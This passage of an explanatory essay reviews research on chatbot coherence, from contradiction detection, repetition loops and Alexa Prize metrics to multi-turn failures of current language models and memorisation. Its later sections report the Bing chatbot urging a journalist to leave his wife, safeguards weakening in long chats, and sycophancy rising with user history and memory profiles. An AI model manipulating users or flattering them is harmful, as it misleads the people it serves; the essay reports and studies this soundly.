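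Another approach was to check each reply for contradictions before sending it. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, trained a program to recognise when one sentence contradicts another and used it to reorder a retrieval chatbot's candidate replies, which reduced contradictions of the chatbot's assigned profile. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, extended the idea to contradictions of any kind. They paid people to continue existing conversations so that the last speaker contradicted something they had said earlier, and collected 17,713 examples. Their detector compares a proposed reply with each of the same speaker's earlier turns and uses the highest contradiction score.

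The researchers tested the contradiction detector on BlenderBot, a generative chatbot from Facebook. When BlenderBot picked each word at random from the 40 most probable, human judges found that 31.8% of its replies contradicted something it had said earlier. When the detector chose among 40 such replies, the figure fell to 25.6%. When BlenderBot used beam search instead, the detector lowered the figure from 38.3% to 32.0%. Because the researchers picked the test conversations so that half had originally ended in a contradiction, these figures don't show how often BlenderBot normally contradicts itself.

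The detector's own count fell much further, from 29.0% to 1.1%. The replies it picked usually passed its own test, but people could still see contradictions in many of them. Making the chatbot bigger had not solved the problem either. Nie and colleagues report that the largest BlenderBot, with 9.4 billion adjustable numbers, still contradicted itself.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) changed the training instead in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. Ordinary training only raises the probability of recorded replies. They also gave the network examples of bad replies, with a penalty of −log(1 − *p*) for each word, where *p* is the probability the network gives that word. The penalty is about 0.01 for a word with a probability of 1% and 2.3 for a word at 90%, so training lowers the probability of the words in bad replies.

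In one example, a speaker has just said they do not like running. The ordinary network assigned "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so the contradiction was the more likely reply. After the new training, the figures were 226.9 and 9.4. The researchers suspected that contradictions had scored well because they share so many words with the sentence they contradict. The ordinary network assigned a neutral remark a higher probability than a contradiction 18% of the time, compared with 78% after the new training. With whole conversations as context, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. This is a large effect, but the researchers tested pairs of ready-made sentences and did not count contradictions in live conversation.

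### Stuck on a phrase

The networks also repeated themselves, sometimes endlessly. For *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continue 5,000 passages from web pages. Chatbots of the time chose their words in the same ways, though this test did not involve conversation. In one continuation, beam search repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over.

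Greedy search ended in a loop in 74% of the passages and beam search in 29%, compared with 0.28% for text written by people. The researchers found that each time a phrase appears, it becomes more likely to appear again. According to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), a sentence usually becomes more probable after appearing just once. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced the problem to repetition in the training text and greatly reduced it by making networks rely less on repeated words during training. The two explanations are compatible, since a network could learn to repeat from its training text and then reinforce the repetition with its own output.

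Drawing words at random avoids most loops, but it sometimes picks unsuitable words. Each has a tiny probability, but there are thousands of them, so together they come up often enough to make the text incoherent. One passage about stranded whales mentioned a nonexistent animal called an "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues' solution, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable words, keeping just enough of them to reach a set share of the total probability, often 95%. Suppose the next word after "The kettle is" has a 40% chance of being "boiling", 25% "on", 20% "whistling" and 10% "empty", while all other words share the last 5%. Nucleus sampling would draw only from those four words. With this method, only 0.36% of passages ended in a loop, close to the human figure.

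The training penalty also helped. When Li, Roller and colleagues applied it to repeated phrases, repetition within a chatbot's replies fell by 89% and copying from earlier in the conversation fell by 69%, while the network predicted human replies about as well as before.

Loops have since become rarer but have not disappeared. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found that two small models released in 2024 and 2025 looped in 0% and 7% of their answers in ordinary prose, and in 21% and 16% on tasks that called for structured output, such as lists of records. They also showed that nucleus sampling can make a loop impossible to leave, because it discards every alternative once the repeated word's probability alone reaches the sampling threshold.

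### Smith's diagnosis

Barry Smith presented *Neural Chitchat*, which he wrote with Landgrebe, at a workshop in May 2021, when most of these results were available. Smith and Landgrebe first complain of "double blandness", by which they mean that chatbots keep using the same stock expressions and don't move the conversation forward in any way that would interest the user. They blame the training text, which is full of such expressions.

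The experiments clearly support the complaint about stock expressions, but the training text is only part of the cause. Li, Galley and colleagues got much more varied replies from a network trained on the same text just by changing how the program chose them. Making a chatbot move a conversation forward is harder, and the reply about being the only one in the world shows that varied wording doesn't achieve it.

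The second complaint is that the replies have no grounding in context. Smith and Landgrebe's example is the sentence "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall." British tourists might say it while planning a visit to the Somme battlefields, and Oklahoma truck drivers might say it about the road from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana. Earlier turns would normally make clear which journey was meant. The complaint is partly fair, because the shuffling test found that networks made little use of earlier turns in small talk. But the results on finding a common friend contradict Smith and Landgrebe's claim that such systems take no account of context at all. By context they also mean the speakers' surroundings, plans and tone of voice, which none of these experiments tested. They add that nobody could collect a representative sample of conversations for every particular context.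 That is close to saying that conversation cannot be modelled at all, which these experiments can't settle.

Their third complaint is that chatbots become more incoherent as a conversation goes on. They say this happens because the programs can't keep track of the conversation, and because the training text is itself a "model of inconsistency", since it consists of fragments from many different dialogues. The second reason fits the evidence well, as does their remark that speaker profiles helped only slightly. But none of these experiments measured whether replies got worse from turn to turn. Replies probably did get worse, if only because a chatbot that has said more about itself has more to contradict.

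The evidence is weakest for their claim that such programs merely mimic stored pairs of sentences. The claim reasonably describes most of XiaoIce's replies, which came from a database, but Vinyals and Le's network gave sensible answers to questions that were not in its training text. Many replies from such networks were stock phrases, but a network must have learned something more general than which reply followed which message to use a stock phrase in answer to a new question.

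## How long could chatbots keep people talking, and how was it measured?

In the experiments on early neural chatbots, researchers mostly scored single replies. To measure how long a chatbot can keep people talking, they have to let people talk to it until they choose to stop. Amazon did this on a large scale with the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams that it launched in 2016 and had held five times by 2023. The teams built voice-based socialbots, which are chatbots for open-ended conversation. When customers said "Alexa, let's chat" to a smart speaker, Amazon connected them to one of the competing socialbots.

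According to Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge 2022*, to meet the goal a socialbot had to score at least 4 out of 5 from a panel of judges, and at least two-thirds of its conversations in the final had to stay coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. The first team to do both would win its university a $1 million research grant. No team had done so by the end of the fourth contest, as Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize* shows, and none did in the fifth.

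Each of the top three teams in 2021 had at least one conversation that reached 20 minutes, according to VentureBeat's *Amazon taps its SocialBot challenge to boost conversational AI*. That had happened only once in the three earlier contests.

### Judges and customers

Amazon published separate results from the finals and from customers at home, and the two are easy to confuse. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) describe the finals in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems*. One person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened. Once two of the three judges thought the conversation should end, the clock stopped and the judges rated the conversation from one to five stars. Customers at home could leave whenever they liked. Alexa then asked them "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", and they answered on a scale from one to five.

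The judges gave the first winner, Sounding Board from the University of Washington, a score of 3.17, according to Amazon's *University of Washington Students Win Inaugural Alexa Prize*. The second winner, Gunrock, had a slightly lower score and slightly shorter conversations, according to Amazon's *2018 Alexa Prize Winner Is the University of California, Davis*. The table lists the finals separately from the customers' conversations.

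| Year | Conversations | Score out of 5 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Final, winner | 3.17 | Mean 10 min 22 s |
| 2018 | Final, winner | 3.1 | Mean 9 min 59 s |
| 2020 | Final, winner | 3.81 | Under 6 min 21 s (mean of all finalists) |
| 2021 | Final, winner | 3.28 | Mean 14 min 14 s |
| 2018 | Customers, typical | 3.61 (average) | Median 2 min 18 s |
| 2020 | Customers, best results | 3.71 (best seven-day average) | 90th percentile 14 min 19 s |
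| 2021 | Customers, best results | 3.56 (best seven-day average) | 90th percentile 12 min 7 s |
| 2023 | Customers, best results | 3.50 (best seven-day average) | 90th percentile 9 min 8 s |

Emory University's *Emory team makes finals in Amazon's Alexa Prize for artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the score of 3.81 an average user rating, but it probably came from the final. The same article reports a score of 3.17 for the runner-up, Stanford, although customers had rated all five finalists at 3.56 or higher the month before.

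If so, the best score in any final came from a year of short conversations. VentureBeat reports that the 2021 finalists averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds, more than double the 2020 average, so the table gives the 2020 figure as "under 6 min 21 s". University at Buffalo's *UB team earns bronze in Alexa socialbot competition* (2021) reports that the third-placed socialbot in 2021 talked for half a minute longer than the winner but scored lower. Keeping a conversation going and making it good seem to be somewhat different skills.

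The durations in the lower half of the table are also not directly comparable. The 2018 figure of 2 minutes 18 seconds is a median, so half of the conversations were shorter. The 2020 figure is a 90th percentile, which only one conversation in ten exceeds. Comparing the two would suggest that conversations became six times as long in two years. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, give the 90th percentile for both years' finalists at the end of the semifinals, and it rose by about a quarter, from 598 seconds to 739. They prefer this measure because they think it indicates how long a socialbot can keep a dedicated person interested, which is reasonable, although nine out of ten conversations had ended by then.

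The ratings depend heavily on who gives them. In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, Hu, Liu and colleagues asked outsiders to rate 930 conversations that customers had already rated. The customers' average was 3.37 and the outsiders' was 2.84. Customers gave the top mark 311 times and outsiders 27 times. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.207, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Part of the explanation may be that customers were asked whether they would like to talk again, and people can enjoy a muddled conversation or find a coherent one dull.

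Gabriel and colleagues also had people judge the socialbots' turns one by one. The judges rated 65% of the 2020 finalists' turns as coherent, meaning comprehensible and on topic, and the best socialbot reached 70%. These programs kept some people talking for a quarter of an hour even though about a third of their turns were not coherent.

### From scripts to language models

Most of these socialbots combined several methods, as XiaoIce did, and many also had hand-written scripts for popular topics such as films. The team behind a 2018 socialbot called Alana switched off its components one at a time, and Khatri and colleagues report that ratings fell most without a rule-based module named ELIZA.

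The socialbots also kept conversations going by often steering people towards topics for which their makers had prepared plenty of material, especially films. When Amazon put the 2018 winner back into service in 2020 for comparison, 37% of its interactions were about films, against 5% to 20% for the new finalists. Steering is a sensible way around Descartes's problem, since a machine can't be prepared for every conversation. But Khatri and colleagues found that abrupt changes of topic went with lower ratings.

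In 2020 and 2021 many teams added neural networks that composed replies, often as a backup for when the scripts had nothing suitable. Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, report that the fifth contest was the first in which some socialbots competed successfully without any hand-written content. These socialbots used written instructions to a language model to handle every topic, and they covered a wider range of topics than earlier socialbots.

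Ratings were nevertheless lower "across the board" than in 2021, according to Johnston and colleagues. They attribute the drop to higher expectations of socialbots among a public that had by then tried language models elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues had suggested two years earlier that customers' expectations were rising, and they had better evidence. In 2021 Amazon again let some customers talk to the previous winner, and its rating was 9.7% lower than the year before. The drop may reflect a change in the customers, since the program was the same, but nobody had updated its store of facts, and chatting about last year's films and news made it a worse companion. The new socialbots seem to have got worse too. People who marked individual replies gave the 2021 finalists an average of 2.46 out of 5, down from 2.88, and Hu and colleagues partly blame teams that had replaced reliable scripts with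 experiments.

For 2023 the effect of expectations is even harder to isolate, because the socialbots had other problems. Language models took longer to reply, and customers disliked waiting. The socialbots also still contradicted themselves and often changed the subject before the customer was ready. "Across the board" is also too strong, because the best one-day ratings eventually passed those of 2021. The drop to 9 minutes 8 seconds depends on the device too. For customers whose device had a screen, where the socialbot could show pictures and text, the figure was 14 minutes 27 seconds.

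### Counting turns

Microsoft's developers judged XiaoIce by the average number of turns in a session. They reported an average of 23, which they said was higher than for other chatbots and even for conversations between people. Khatri and colleagues reported that the 2018 socialbots averaged 14.6 turns. These figures are only roughly comparable, because some developers count a message and its reply as one turn and others count them as two.

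Turn counts are easy to collect and show that people chose to carry on, but they are also easy to inflate. In 2017 some Alexa Prize teams added games and quizzes, and the average number of turns jumped. Amazon told the teams to remove the games and banned games the following year. A misunderstanding can also raise the count, because "Please repeat what you said" and the customer's second attempt add two turns.

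In *Let's Chat*, Soper, Pacquetet and colleagues (2022) analysed what people said in 8,650 conversations with one of the 2021 finalists. These contained 346,554 turns, or about 40 per conversation. The customers' median turn was three words long and the socialbot's was 21. When asked what they thought of the state of the economy, one customer answered, "Hit bad." With turns like these, the socialbot does most of the talking, and a long conversation may consist largely of the customer listening.

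The customers also strayed from the topic, but deliberately. When the socialbot asked one of them about a favourite ice cream flavour, the customer replied, "Let's talk about aliens." Soper and colleagues found abrupt changes of topic in 4% of customers' turns. People rarely do this to each other, but they may see no need to be polite to a program that will respond to anything. Abrupt changes of topic are therefore not always evidence that the chatbot can't follow a conversation.

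### Scoring each reply

Google's researchers used a measure of quality for Meena, a generative chatbot trained on social media conversations. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, had crowd workers read conversations and answer two questions about each reply. Does it make sense in this context? If so, is it specific to this context? The sensibleness and specificity average is the mean of the two percentages:

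$$\text{SSA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\%\ \text{sensible} + \%\ \text{specific})$$

The second question is meant to penalize bland replies. A chatbot that gave only stock replies such as "I don't know" could never score above 50%.

| Speaker | Sensibleness and specificity average |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena | 79% |
| Mitsuku (hand-written rules) | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 56% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

People score below 100% largely because they also say bland things. Meena's score was much closer to theirs than to Cleverbot's, which is striking for a program that composed its own replies. Versions of the network that predicted text better, as measured by lower perplexity, also got higher scores from these judges.

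XiaoIce, known for its 23 turns per session, gave the fewest sensible and specific replies in this test, which is a problem for anyone who relies on turn counts. The comparison with the other chatbots is approximate because XiaoIce converses in Chinese. Its users may have stayed for sympathy or entertainment, which the Google measure does not assess.

The measure has its own weakness, because it gives every reply equal weight. If a chatbot makes 14 replies and forgets the user's name in the last one, it still gets 93% for sensibleness, although the user may well feel that it hasn't been listening. The test conversations were also short, at 14 to 28 turns, so a high score is little evidence of what would happen after an hour.

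### "Just chat about anything"

All of these tests of open-ended conversation left people free to talk about whatever they wanted. But in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) argue that people end up having one narrow kind of conversation when they can talk about anything, with a partner they know nothing about and for no particular reason.

Their argument starts from the common ground between speakers. Some of it comes from belonging to the same group, such as a country or a profession, and some from shared experiences. It also includes their current activity. Two strangers at a bus stop both know that they are passing the time, so they know what they can suitably talk about. A customer and a travel agent know that they are planning a trip. Common ground also saves effort, since people who know each other well can convey a great deal in a single word.

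In an earlier study, 48 students kept diaries of their conversations for a week, and researchers sorted what the students recorded into 39 types, including gossip, making plans, breaking bad news and asking a favour. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, used these types to classify a sample of Meena's published conversations and found that almost all the conversations were small talk.

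Google also collected conversations between people for comparison, by connecting its employees at random and asking them to chat about anything. Nearly all of these were small talk too, which suggests that low expectations of machines aren't the reason people make small talk with chatbots. This is the best evidence for the paradox, because the setting was the same but no machine took part.

Doğruöz and Skantze then tested BlenderBot, Facebook's chatbot, on other kinds of conversation. In an ordinary "just chat" evaluation, judges had rated it about as highly as the people in Google's comparison conversations. In the new test, a tester opened with lines such as "We have 1000 dollars. Let's decide how we spend it together." BlenderBot did much worse than a person given the same openings, and its conversations lacked coherence in most of the conversation types tested. This was a small pilot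 study in which the tester was playing a part, so we can't tell from it how large the gap was. But it shows that a chatbot can match people at small talk and still do worse than them at making a joint decision.

The objection applies slightly less well to the Alexa Prize. Customers received hardly any instructions, but they drew on their experience of Alexa as an assistant. In Soper and colleagues' data, customers used 35% of their queries to request information or to ask the socialbot to do something, such as sing. In 38.9% of conversations, the customer addressed it as "Alexa" at least once, as if giving the assistant a command. These customers had some common ground with the machine, but it came from a different activity than the one Amazon wanted to test.

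Meena's score of 79%, against 86% for people, comes from small talk between strangers and gives no reason to expect a similar gap when they plan a holiday or settle an argument. The Alexa Prize durations could make the socialbots look better or worse than they were. Customers had little reason to stay, so the median of about two minutes may reflect the invitation as much as the socialbots. Jakub Konrád, who led the winning team in 2021, pointed out that it is hard to lead a long, meaningful conversation with someone you have only just met. A human volunteer in the socialbot's place might also have lost many customers early, and without a figure for that, nobody can say how much of the shortfall from 20 minutes was due to the socialbot.

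Small talk, however, requires little memory. The shuffling experiments suggested that the last turn is often enough to predict the next one. A socialbot that moves from films to pets to music can also start over with each topic, so it could talk for 14 minutes without needing anything the customer said in the first minute.

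## Do today's language models still lose the thread?

Current language models hold long, coherent conversations and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But they still do badly when a user reveals a request a little at a time, and some of their strangest behaviour appears only in very long chats.

### What changed

A current model receives the earlier turns along with each new message, so any part of them can affect each word of the reply. Jabberwacky told Liz that it was a banker living in Canada. If a current model had told her this, the word "Canada" would still be in the text it was continuing. Many early neural chatbots also received the earlier turns, but made little use of them in small talk.

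Language models got better at keeping the thread because networks grew larger and training texts longer. To predict a word on page 200 of a novel, a network has to keep track of who has died and who is married to whom. A network that has learned to do this can also keep track of what was said in a conversation. It also doesn't need a stored reply for every possible conversation history, a requirement that retrieval chatbots could never meet.

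Developers then train the model on human judgements. Typically, people compare two replies to the same message, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes the model towards replies that this network scores highly. People seldom prefer "I don't know", though it may be the most likely reply in a corpus of film subtitles. This training also gives the model a consistent manner and description of itself, so it is much less likely to claim to be a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in the next.

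The effect is clearest in coding agents, language models that write programs, run them and use the results to decide what to do next. The programmer Simon Willison says these agents became dependable enough for daily work in November 2025. An agent that lost track of its task every few steps would be useless for such work.

### One piece at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made capable models fail by cutting ordinary test questions into pieces. One question asks how long Jay needs to reach 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt in an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

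In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt. Another language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece of the problem per message, choosing whichever best fits the conversation. The software checks each answer the tested model offers, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out.

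Suppose the model has been told everything except the melting. The natural answer is three hours. Once it is told about the melting, it has to abandon that answer and do a different calculation.

The newest results are from *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), which tested five models on six kinds of task, scored out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower with split instructions than with whole ones, and Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 points lower. The much older GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok had the highest score on whole instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's ordinary test score does not reliably predict how well it will perform in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same with questions that require several facts. One model's 5.1-point lead over another disappeared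 when the questions were split, and letting models look up documents did not remove the loss.

The original study was larger. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on about 600 instructions and ran each conversation ten times, for a total of more than 200,000. The models had to write Python programs, database queries, commands for other software, captions for tables, answers to arithmetic problems, and summaries of about twenty documents. These are the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time:

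| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Software commands | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The middle column rules out the simplest explanation, that splitting the instructions lost information or made them harder to follow. When the models got all the pieces as a list in a single message, their scores averaged 95.1% of those with the original wording. The conversations did not overflow the context window either. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add that every task fitted into 20,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. They also point out that the split test was generous in one respect,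 since a model could make several attempts and the best one counted.

The study's main figure is an average loss of 39%, measured as a share of the original score. In arithmetic, for instance, Gemini lost 25.9 points, which is 29% of its original 90.2. The researchers calculated this share for each model and task, then averaged the results. The study's introduction also describes a loss in percentage points, a fall of 25 from 90% to 65%.

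That doesn't fully explain the difference, because a fall from 90 to 65 is a loss of only 28%. The scores in the paper's main table average about 67 for whole instructions and 40 for split ones, a loss of about 27 points, or two-fifths. So the 39% is a fair summary of the experiment. The 90 and 65 look more like the stronger models' arithmetic scores.

Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. This is a rather small improvement compared with how much models improved at most other tasks over the same period.

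### Able but unreliable

A model picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem in one run and fail in the next. Laban and colleagues used the ten runs to separate two quantities. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores, roughly what it achieves on a good day. Its unreliability is the gap between good and bad days:

$$U = \text{percentile}_{90} - \text{percentile}_{10}$$

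Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. The more capable models were also more reliable when given whole instructions, but all 15 were about equally unreliable when the instructions were split.

Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly keep their ability but lose their dependability. Their measure exaggerates this somewhat. Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole question, but in only two when it gets the pieces. Its aptitude, which is its 90th percentile score, stays at 100 because two of the ten runs succeeded. The whole decline then counts as unreliability, although the two successes do show that the model can solve the problem.

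Making a model's replies less random helps little when instructions are split. With temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 points on whole instructions but stayed at about 30 on split ones. Models aren't perfectly repeatable even at that setting, and a slightly different first reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### Answering too soon

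Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for causes, and the most important is probably that the models answer too early. In the arithmetic and programming tasks, conversations in which the model first offered an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it first answered in the last fifth.

Once an answer is in the transcript, the model tends to patch it instead of starting again. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction was split across the conversation than when it was given whole, which suggests they still contained remnants of earlier guesses.

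The researchers also blame long replies. In five of the six tasks, a model's runs with the longest replies scored worse than those with the shortest, perhaps because a long reply can contain more assumptions. The two models that reasoned at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies that were a third longer, and their scores fell about as much as the other models' did.

Finally, models neglected the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, each turn brought new documents. In the eighth summary, 20% of the citations were to the latest documents, while 8% were to those from the second and third turns.

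These are correlations, and they overlap. A long reply is more likely to contain a premature answer, and a model that has already gone wrong may write more as it tries to correct itself. But another test supports the general diagnosis, showing that several turns are harmless if the model never has to take anything back. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. A new sentence rarely changes the translation of the previous one, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

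This may also be why a model that can work on a program all day can get the problem about Jay's snowballs wrong. A coding agent usually starts with a fuller description of its task, and when the program fails, the computer prints an error message, whereas the simulated user only supplies the next piece of the problem.

A person would probably have asked what Jay still had to do. Models do ask questions, but *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that they underestimate how much information is missing and stop asking before they have enough. Training seems to be part of the cause. If people or programs judge each reply separately, a confident answer can look more helpful than a question, even when the question would have led to a better answer later.

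Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tested in *Found in Conversation* whether different training could fix this in five fairly small models. They first trained each model on examples in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, and answers only when it has everything. This made the models too hesitant, so they added a second stage in which one copy of each model served as a teacher for another. The teacher got all the pieces in a single message, the student got them over several turns, and training moved the student's word probabilities for the final answer towards the teacher's.

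The trained models recovered 75% to 100% of the performance they had lost on arithmetic, and with a little more training they also recovered most of the loss on database queries and software commands. As Chen and colleagues argue, this means the models already had the ability but were failing to use it. However, the training conversations had the same artificial form as the test, so we don't yet know how well the training works with real users.

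Warning a model that the user might reveal things gradually helps only a little. When Laban and colleagues added such a note to the model's instructions, scores rose by 1%.

The researchers believe their simulation understates the problem, because real users change their minds, misunderstand things and leave out details. That is plausible, but the simulation could also overstate it. A real user who gets "three hours" may well reply "No, you've forgotten that they melt", which is more useful than the bare fact that 2 melt every 15 minutes. And few people would spread one sum over five messages. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable when instructions were split into just two pieces, but the researchers had chosen complicated instructions.

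### Misled by its own replies

Early neural chatbots went wrong partly because they ignored the earlier conversation, while current models can go wrong by relying on it too heavily, especially on their own replies.

One remedy that Laban and colleagues tried was to have the simulated user, at the end of a failed conversation, tell the model that its answers had been wrong, restate every piece of information and ask it to try again. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 on four of the tasks. But when the model was given the same list in a fresh conversation, it scored 90.9. It had all the information in both cases, so something about the old conversation lowered its score.

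Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested whether a model's own earlier replies contribute to the loss. They ran 103 of the split arithmetic problems on four models, keeping the user's messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with a note that it had responded. The models recovered part of the loss. In some of the conversations where this change helped, the model had originally made up a detail early on and then treated it as a fact.

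They also studied 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with five to ten exchanges, and the results were less one-sided. Deleting the chatbot's earlier replies modestly lowered the quality of its later ones, as judged by another language model. For three of the four models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary did about as well as keeping the full text, or better. Part of the reason is that people often change the subject. About 36% of the users' later messages were new requests that made sense on their own.

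However, a chatbot's earlier replies still cause errors in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues found that they caused errors in 14% of GPT-5.2's turns, and at least once in 39% of conversations. In one example, a user had asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and later wanted to use t-SNE instead. The new code kept a setting meant for UMAP, which introduced a bug.

To test whether the amount of text caused the errors, the researchers took the turns with the most common errors and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. All the errors disappeared. This was partly to be expected, since a model can't carry over a mistake from a reply that has been removed, but it does show that long irrelevant text didn't produce the same errors. In one case, GPT-5.2 treated the filler as its own earlier replies and apologised for the "unrelated garbage text".

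*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* gives the best idea of how much of the loss this explains. The researchers took 2,973 finished conversations from the split-instruction test, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. The five models had lost about 19 points on average, so replacing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

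The average effect was small, but there were large effects in both directions. In the tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores for software commands rose by 22 points, while those for programming fell by 13. Perhaps a half-finished program is often worth keeping despite its mistakes, whereas a wrong command is useless. Some of the new successes must be luck, because a model that tries again will sometimes succeed without any editing. To check this, the researchers had Qwen3-14B write some answers again with the transcript unchanged, and it still did considerably better with the edited transcripts.

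They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements made no difference, though, and the harmful replies were no more likely to be recent than old, so a simple rule, such as deleting everything but the last few turns, is unlikely to work well.

The model's own words are one cause of the loss, but apparently not the main one. Blanking them also removes things the model needs, so they probably account for more than a seventh of the loss. Another possible cause is that a model does worse at combining requirements when they are scattered over several messages.

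### When there is no task

All these tests have answers that a program can mark or a judge can compare. Laban and colleagues say they did not test more open-ended tasks. In open-ended conversation, the best-known problems concern character more than facts.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, using a language model from OpenAI. During a two-hour conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. On 17 February it limited users to five questions per session and fifty per day, but it started to relax the limits within days.

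This failure differs from Jabberwacky's because Bing's replies were closely related to the earlier conversation, while Jabberwacky's often had nothing to do with it. A language model continues the text it has, and when that text is full of emotional declarations, another one becomes more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale in GPT-2, where repeating a phrase made it more probable.

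Chatbots can also drift out of a character they have been assigned. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues told chatbots how to behave and then let them talk. Within eight exchanges, the models were following the instructions noticeably less well. The researchers attributed this to the opening instructions losing influence as the conversation grew. They tested GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model, both long out of date, but the problem persisted in later models. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards, which it described as reliable in short exchanges, could weaken in long ones.

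Anthropic ran a purer test of where a conversation goes when nobody steers it. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, a report published with the model in May 2025, the company connected two copies of the model and let them talk about anything. Nearly every conversation soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence. The copies then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages.

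Each reply followed from the one before, so the two copies didn't lose the thread in the ordinary sense. But they had the same tendencies and reinforced them in each other, with no third party to question or interrupt them. Two people with nothing to do don't reliably end up exchanging blank messages. The experiment is weak evidence of how the model behaves with a human partner, who changes the subject and has their own goals.

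A different risk with a human partner is that models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Human judgements probably encourage this, since people often prefer replies that support their opinions. Shomik Jain and colleagues, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without that history. The models were generally more agreeable when they had the history.

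Excessive agreement increased most when a model had a memory profile, a summary of what it has learned about a user. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 45% with one. Many chatbots now keep such notes between sessions. When a conversation goes wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to summarise the user's requirements and pasting the summary into a new chat. That removes the old wrong answers, but the memory profile, if the chatbot has one, carries over to the new chat.

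## How much of a language model's output is copied from its training text?

Unlike a retrieval chatbot, which stores its replies in a form people can read, a language model keeps only a long list of numbers, called parameters, that were adjusted during training. Developers could delete the training text afterwards without changing the model's replies. Even so, some models can reproduce a whole novel almost word for word.

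### How a model recites without a stored text

Training on a passage raises the probability the model gives to each word in it, given the words before. One pass makes little difference, and training on other text partly undoes it. But a famous speech or a software licence may occur thousands of times in the training text, and then the model predicts almost every word of it with near certainty.

The probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, as it was for the replies of early neural chatbots. Over fifty words, small differences add up to a great deal:

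| Probability of each word | Chance that all 50 words come out intact |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 1 in 1,000 trillion |
| 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 95.1% |

Many words in ordinary writing are hard to predict because the writer could have continued in several ways. A model that has learned English well but has not stored a particular novel will almost never reproduce a fifty-word passage from it by chance. If a model reliably reproduces the passage, some of its parameters must encode it.

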